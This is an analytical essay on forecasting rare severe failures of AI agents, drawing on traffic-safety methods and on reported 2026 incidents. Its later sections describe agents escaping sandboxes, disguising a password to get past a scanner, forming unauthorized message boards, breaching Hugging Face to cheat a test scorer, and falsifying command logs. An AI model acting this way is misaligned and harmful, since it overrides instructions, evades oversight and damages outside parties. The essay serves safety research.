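Another experiment is closer to what agents do. Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant. They then gave the model they were testing questions with two possible actions, one of which would gain it power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad action more likely than not, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. But a choice between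 two written options is much easier to measure than a long task with real tools, and the model might behave differently in such a task.

Elicitation probability is the probability of the harmful answer itself, so an analyst who uses it doesn't have to assume that a minor event would have grown into a severe one. Traffic engineers who rely on near misses need that assumption because they can't repeat the same moment at an intersection 10,000 times to see how often it ends in a crash.

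### Newer work on agents

OpenAI has tested its forecasts of how often new models will misbehave against the rates measured after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the last answer from users' conversations with an older model and had the new model write it instead. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

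The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real service. They estimate that no error would have exceeded about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one, but it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

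For agents, they used about 120,000 coding jobs that OpenAI employees had given an agent. As with replaying refused commands, the replies from outside systems were missing, so another AI model simulated them. It had access to the original record, a copy of the code from that time, past responses to similar commands and read-only versions of network services. When a judge model was shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these sources, the figure was 11.6%. When the model that had done the original jobs repeated them in simulation, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs.

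These results are encouraging for common misbehavior, but they don't extend to rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to the method.

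Several papers from 2026 therefore use importance sampling, which makes the failure more frequent on purpose and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails once in a million runs, and researchers alter it so that it fails once in ten. They run the altered model 1,000 times and get 100 failures. For each failure, they calculate how much less likely the original model was to produce that exact text. If each was 100,000 times less likely, the 100 failures together count as 0.001 of a failure, and 0.001 failures in 1,000 runs is a rate of one in a million. Measuring that rate by running the original model would have taken several million runs.

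*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this technique to supply the harm probabilities that Jones and colleagues' forecasts require. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) develops it for agents that might, for example, delete a production database or make an irreversible payment. But a long run can go wrong in many ways. If the altered model usually fails by deleting files, while the original would more often send them to a stranger, a small sample can miss most of the risk. Evaluators also have to be able to alter the model, which outsiders usually can't do.

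*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examines the related question of whether extra training has made a rare failure rarer. It amplifies the failure by reversing the training's change to the model's scores for each possible next word. The paper warns against simply extending a line fitted to the amplified rates, because in its own example the line already failed just outside the fitted range. The same warning applies to every extrapolation in this section.

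### Volume is rarely the limit after release

Agents accumulate experience much faster than cars. Suppose a provider's agents run 10 million sessions a day. This figure is invented but plausible, since Anthropic has already searched 481 million transcripts of its models' work. To show at 95% confidence that a certain severe failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10 million sessions, the provider needs 30 million sessions without one, or three days of use.

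The provider also has to notice the failures. If its monitoring would catch only half of them, it needs twice as many sessions, and if it doesn't know how many the monitoring would catch, it can't tell what a clean record shows about the failure rate. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates its failure rates three times, first counting only harmful answers, then adding answers the model should have refused to give, then adding gibberish.

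High volume also means more harm, because the expected number of failures is the number of sessions multiplied by the failure rate. An agent that fails severely once in 10 million sessions would cause about one severe failure a day for this provider. The provider would learn the rate quickly, but only from failures that harmed its customers. Before release, it has only tests and simulations, and their value depends on the following assumptions.

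### The same conditions in test and use

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They say that using data from a small trial release can partly ensure this, but not if people's usage later changes.

For ordinary chat, a mismatch may matter less than expected. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent ones. The average error rose only from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which is reassuring about common misbehavior in conversations without many tools. They caution that this result is not evidence about a model that gains a new ability, because old conversations don't contain situations that only the new ability makes possible.

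Driving doesn't satisfy this assumption either, since crash rates differ from city to city. But few people try to make a robotaxi crash, whereas attackers try many prompts on an AI model and repeat the ones that work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that such attacks can make catastrophic failures much more common. An analyst could correct for accidental changes in use by weighting old sessions to match the new mix, but this doesn't help against an attack nobody had tried before.

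Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test, which a car's software has no comparable way to do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work, it labeled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for their simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

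### Independent sessions

The zero-failure formula multiplies (1 − *p*) by itself *n* times, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Suppose that the provider's 30 million clean sessions come from 3,000 companies with 10,000 sessions each. If the failure occurs at random across sessions, its rate is below 1 in 10 million sessions. But if it depends entirely on how a company has set up its agent, and would appear within the first few hundred sessions, each company's later sessions add no evidence. There are then only 3,000 trials, and the provider can conclude only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 companies have the dangerous setup, so the next thousand customers could easily include one.

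Agents can also influence one another, as they did in the UK test. Driving has a milder version of the problem. Every Waymo car with the same release has the same faults, so two cars that enter the same kind of construction zone are not independent evidence about whether the software recognizes one. The interval of 0.002 to 0.03 ignores this dependence and is probably somewhat too narrow. The problem is milder in driving because cars on different streets meet different traffic, whereas thousands of customers may give an agent the same template.

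A simple remedy is to calculate the interval using the company, rather than the session, as the unit. The resulting interval is wider but reflects the uncertainty more accurately. The analyst must know which sessions share a setup, which a provider can usually tell from its accounts.

### An unchanged system

Kalra and Paddock's fleet would have driven for 12.5 years, and its maker would have replaced the software many times in that period. Waymo's total also combines many software releases, so it is only indirect evidence about the current one.

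Agents could be easier to study than cars in one respect, because each version could produce more data before it is replaced. If Waymo released new software every month, each version would drive about 15 million miles. Even with no serious-injury crashes in that time, Waymo could show only that the rate was below 0.2 per million miles, barely under the human benchmark of 0.21. A provider with 10 million sessions a day would have 300 million sessions per monthly version, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 million if the other assumptions held.

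But a new model can fail in new ways as well as at different rates. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no record of earlier models could have predicted its rate, although an audit of the simulated conversations would have found it before release. An agent's behavior also depends on its tools and instructions, which customers can change at any time without a new release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, partly because the model's instructions changed. An operator would therefore need to record the whole configuration and restart the count when any important part of it changed.

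### A surrogate that leads to the harm

Extreme value theory requires near misses and crashes to lie on one scale. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) explicitly assumes this, treating collisions as the most extreme conflicts. The assumption is plausible for rear-end crashes, since a car can't hit the one in front without the gap closing to zero. It is less plausible when a driver falls asleep and leaves the road, because there may be no other vehicle for measuring time to collision and no series of near misses beforehand.

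For most agent failures, nobody has found a quantity that shrinks to zero as harm approaches. For example, there is no known measure of how close an overwritten spreadsheet is to a break-in at another company, so even a thousand overwritten spreadsheets can't be used to estimate how often such break-ins will happen. Elicitation probability avoids this problem for a single answer, but an agent may cause harm only after hundreds of steps.

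An analyst could instead divide the path to the harm into stages and estimate the chance of passing each one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses a similar division to estimate the probability that a model produces a particular word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent looks outside its permitted folder in 1 run in 100, then finds a password 1 time in 50, and then uses it 1 time in 20. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000, so the analyst would need about a million runs to observe ten cases directly. By saving the agent's state at each stage and restarting it from there, the analyst could run 1,000 trials per stage and expect the agent to pass the three stages 10, 20 and 50 times.

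On such a path, looking outside the folder is a precursor in the strict sense, an event that must happen before the harm can. However, the estimate covers only the listed paths. If the agent can also get the password by asking a colleague, the true rate is higher than 1 in 100,000, and none of the 3,000 trials would show it.

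## Whether minor and severe agent failures share causes: the incidents of 2026

When an analyst can list the stages that lead to a harm, an early stage is a precursor by definition. Most minor failures, such as an overwritten spreadsheet, are not stages in such a sequence. They can be precursors only if the mechanism that causes them also causes severe failures, because only then will removing it reduce both.

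Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents cause 100 minor failures a month. Ninety happen because an agent misreads an instruction, and 1 in 100,000 of those becomes severe. Ten happen because an agent tries to get around a restriction, and 1 in 1,000 of those becomes severe. Eliminating the misreadings would reduce minor failures by 90% but severe ones by only 8%, while stopping the attempts to get around restrictions would reduce minor failures by 10% and severe ones by 92%.

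Road crashes show a similar split. Knipling and af Wåhlberg found shared causes within a crash type but not between types. Near misses between two cars may therefore indicate how often cars will collide in that way, but they are a poor guide to how often tired drivers will run off the road. Agent failures have no established types, but the events at OpenAI between April and July 2026 are documented well enough for a first attempt at defining some.

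### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, that it had paused internal use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model, known for disproving a conjecture in geometry, often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

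In one internal test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the public project it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a password, it disguised the password and explained in its comments that this was to get past the scanner.

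OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews everything the model has done on a job and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before. OpenAI judged the misses to be low-severity, although in one of them only a timeout stopped a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill. Access had resumed several weeks before the post, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since.

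OpenAI does not say in the post whether this model was related to the one that attacked Hugging Face. They were probably different models, because OpenAI announced the geometry result in May and began training the new research models, including the one behind the attack, in May and June.

### From a note to a breach

OpenAI described the events that preceded the breach in a technical report published on 26 August. The company let agents in training install software through Artifactory, an internal package service. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online documents the agent could not reach. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file.

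| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–13 May | Left and found notes, which grew into a message board | Apparently nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, a team noticed the message board and the internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Investigated an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue |
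| 4 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Rebuilt it, removed a shared password and blocked the known weakness |
| 8 July | Got back online and started a new message board | Nothing until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Linked its agents to the breach on 20 July |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had started on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a stated weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its products use so that the test would measure the models' full ability.

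Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents acted as they did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had tasks they could not solve in the intended way. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. So they looked for a way to trick the scorer and hoped Hugging Face would hold information about it.

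The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have earned full marks days earlier, and the attack gained them nothing.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents wanted to find the solutions online, but METR thinks they mostly wanted to understand the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 were tagged with both. METR did not have time to check these tags carefully. On either account, the agents attacked another company to cheat on a test.

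The agents generally knew that this was out of scope. One wrote in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". One agent refused to take part, but METR found no case in which an agent alerted a human.

### Whether the earlier events had the same cause

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating to earn a reward, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Agents had shown the first three in training by the end of May. The paused model had also cheated and persisted, though it worked alone.

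The figures on impossible tasks are the strongest evidence for a shared cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved (0.93 ÷ 198 compared with 0.07 ÷ 700). In May, agents had also looked for help when a task lacked a file or document. This suggests a type of failure, comparable to a crash type, in which an agent with an impossible task looks for a way around its limits.

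The share of impossible tasks is uncertain. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate it at 30–40%, more than the 22% of tasks that no model had solved. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so models may have cheated on some impossible tasks and been credited with solving them.

OpenAI's response in early July left this cause in place. The staff who repaired Artifactory closed the route the agents had used but did not remove the impossible tasks or change what the models had learned. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later. Waymo's cars similarly drove into construction zones again after a recall meant to prevent this.

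The paused model's record after its return fits the same explanation, since OpenAI had changed the behavior and serious circumventions stopped. But the comparison is weak because the two models had different tasks and safeguards, and a few weeks of limited use is a short time to look for rare events.

OpenAI had also applied the changes to only one kind of use. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than on research work such as evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, instead of about eight days after it began. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its detection of this behavior after learning what had happened.

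### When minor failures teach severe ones

An agent in training can become more likely to repeat a minor failure, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward, whereas a car that scrapes a bollard does not become more likely to scrape the next one. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site that had no way to set the time. It took control of the machine and changed the time directly, and OpenAI's training process rewarded it. OpenAI later found that this sort of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the breach.

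That model had also trained while the first message board existed, so the May notes may have helped cause the breach as well as being a sign of it. If so, correcting minor failures during training should be worth more than correcting minor collisions, because it also removes what the model learns from those failures.

The same review provides evidence against relying on a simple count of minor events. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant during the training run, but the rate of its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The ratio of severe to minor events therefore rose, and an analyst who tracked only the total would have missed the change.

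### Hindsight

Anyone who knows about the breach will read the May notes as its beginning. After the breach, OpenAI searched millions of records of its models' work for this type of behavior, so it was likely to find earlier examples. The review can show that the behavior came before the breach, but not how often the same behavior occurred without a breach following.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had carried out 50 training runs, that agents left notes for one another in 20 of them, and that the only breach happened in one of those 20. If the notes were treated as a warning, a breach would have followed the warning once in 20 times. Even if the notes had no connection with breaches, there would be a 40% chance that the breach happened in a run with notes.

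On 26 May, agents used passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this event to the July breach, despite the resemblance, and says the agents were doing unrelated research work. The event therefore cannot count as a step toward the breach, but it is evidence for a shared cause, because agents doing separate work went to the same company and used exposed passwords to get in.

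Some people noticed the signs in time, so hindsight does not explain everything. By 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the responders had worked out that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. They advised that the evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

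Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff received in those weeks and rightly dismissed. The decision of 27 June was a bad one if there were only three, but an ordinary one that turned out badly if there were 3,000.

### One event or 700

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. That is 58% of the agents on the board, but at most 3.5% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, assuming there were at least 20,000. Hugging Face suffered one breach.

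The right count depends on what an analyst wants to predict. For estimating how often a large batch of evaluations ends in a breach, the incident is one event, however many agents were involved. The 700 agents are useful for estimating how readily an agent joins an attack that is already under way. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in.

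Treating the 1,200 agents as separate trials would make the result look far more certain than it is. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent units with the formula *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of units and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for independent units to 1 for identical ones. The 1,200 agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones if *ρ* is only 0.1, and to about two if *ρ* is 0.5.

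Failures in a vehicle fleet that runs shared software are also not independent. But one car wrongly driving into a construction zone does not make another car more likely to do so. The fault recurs as often as cars encounter construction zones, so the company can learn from the first few cases before there are hundreds. Even when about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and stopped together, each blocked only its own piece of road.

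Failures spread from one agent to another. Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents were writing to the board. On 11 July, the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that Hugging Face's servers could be made to disclose files. One agent gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

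Coordination also made the failure more severe. Agents divided the work and shared what they found, and one sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some took risks that would probably ruin their own chances in the test because the results would help the others. METR believes that the group reached goals that even a single agent with far more time would probably have missed. A note asking for a file is a minor event when one agent reads it but not when hundreds do, so any record of such events should include how many agents can reach one another.

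### Safeguards that fail together

Each agent ran in its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes depended on Artifactory, and many used the same password to access it. Reliability engineers call the result a common-cause failure, in which several units fail for the same reason.

A severe failure usually requires several safeguards to fail at once, so predicting severe failures from minor ones depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If two safeguards each fail in 1 of 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 10,000 attempts. If one in ten of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause they share, both fail about once in 900 attempts (0.1 × 0.01, plus 0.009²). An analyst who counted the single failures accurately but assumed independence would underestimate the severe ones by a factor of about 11. OpenAI drew the same lesson and now wants its controls to be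 independent of one another.

An earlier incident can also make a later one more likely by leaving behind something that later agents can use. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found security keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access, though the agents had never exchanged a message. Similarly, a car could in principle leave debris for the next one to hit, but road crews clear it away.

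### When an agent recognizes a test

Almost all the well-documented incidents come from tests or training, so their value as precursors depends on whether agents behave the same way in ordinary work. A language model, unlike a car's software, may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

Williams and colleagues' figures on how well GPT-5.2, now an older model, told tests from real conversations give a sense of how much this could matter. In the extreme case, a model would misbehave only when it did not recognize a test. Testers could then see misbehavior only in the 1.1% of traditional tests that GPT-5.2 mistook for real use, while customers could see it in the 94.6% of real conversations that it did not mistake for tests. The rate in real use would be about 86 times the rate in tests. However, GPT-5.2 sorted finished records on request, which is different from noticing a test while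 working, and recognizing a test need not change what a model does.

The breach, by contrast, suggests that minor and severe failures may have different causes. The agents knew they were in a test, and much of their misbehavior came from trying to outwit its scorer, which an invoice agent does not have. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the software and instructions used in ChatGPT, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate in the research setup. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, and the model may have recognized that it was being tested.

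A rate measured in tests could therefore be tens of times too low or a hundred times too high for ordinary use. The mechanism may carry over better than the rate. A coding agent at a software company also has its work checked automatically, and if the customer's checks are impossible to pass, it has a reason to cheat. The Claude models that broke into three organizations had instead misjudged whether their targets were real. That mistake depends on the test setting, so such incidents are a weaker guide to ordinary work.

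Testers can also make agents less likely to recognize that they are being tested, as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated conversations. Minor failures in such simulations should be better precursors of severe failures than minor failures in a benchmark.

### Two readings of the same events

On one reading, minor agent incidents are informative because the same few mechanisms keep recurring. OpenAI saw persistence, cheating and improvised message boards on a small scale weeks before it saw them on a large scale. METR notes that other developers' agents have also set up such boards, as the UK test showed.

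The opposing argument is that a severe failure needs capabilities and opportunities that minor ones do not reveal. Older models gave up when they could not find a way out of a sandbox, so their clean record was no evidence about newer, more persistent models. The Hugging Face breach also needed passwords that strangers had left exposed online, unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, and a model trained for persistence and for working with others. OpenAI calls it a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". One of the three investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the breach is a major warning shot and might be the last one we get. If so, the next severe failure may come without smaller ones before it.

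The events of 2026 support the first reading on why agents misbehave and the second reading on how much damage they do. Most of the causes of the agents' behavior in July were visible in May, but nothing in a request for a missing file indicated that hundreds of agents would later break into another company. Minor incidents therefore helped identify what needed fixing but would not have supported an estimate of the breach's size or probability, though this judgment rests on one company and one breach.

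### What evidence would decide between them

The most direct test is to remove a suspected cause and see whether severe attempts fall along with minor ones. OpenAI could rerun ExploitGym in a sealed environment without the 198 unsolved tasks, or let agents report that a task is impossible without losing marks. If impossible tasks were the cause, discussion of how to cheat should fall by roughly 93%, and attempts to compromise other systems should fall with it. If agents moved on to the hardest remaining tasks, or the attempts continued at the same rate, something else would be the cause.

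Researchers could test the second reading by varying capability and opportunity. They could place weaker and stronger models in the same situation, with the same decoy passwords. If the models exceeded their limits equally often but only the stronger ones used the passwords to do damage, minor failures would show how inclined a model is to exceed its limits, but not how severe the results would be. OpenAI already has evidence of this sort, because agents allowed more reasoning effort joined the message board more often, but the effect of effort on severity would be more useful to know.

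According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether a developer's remedies address the cause. Only a gradual rise leaves time for a warning. OpenAI found a gradual rise in probing, but it has published the trend for only one training run. Results from all its recent runs, including those that ended without an incident, would also make it easier to correct for hindsight, which is difficult while those cases are missing.

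Someone other than the developer should assemble this evidence. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier training incidents and the question of how the behavior arose, so the claim of a shared cause rests mostly on OpenAI's own analysis. METR's team also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, to read most of the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI's terms gave METR much less access and editorial independence than the NTSB has when it investigates a crash.

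The records need checking. METR found that agents had falsified the recorded output of a command in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, apparently always in small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but an analyst counting minor failures would have to know which is right.
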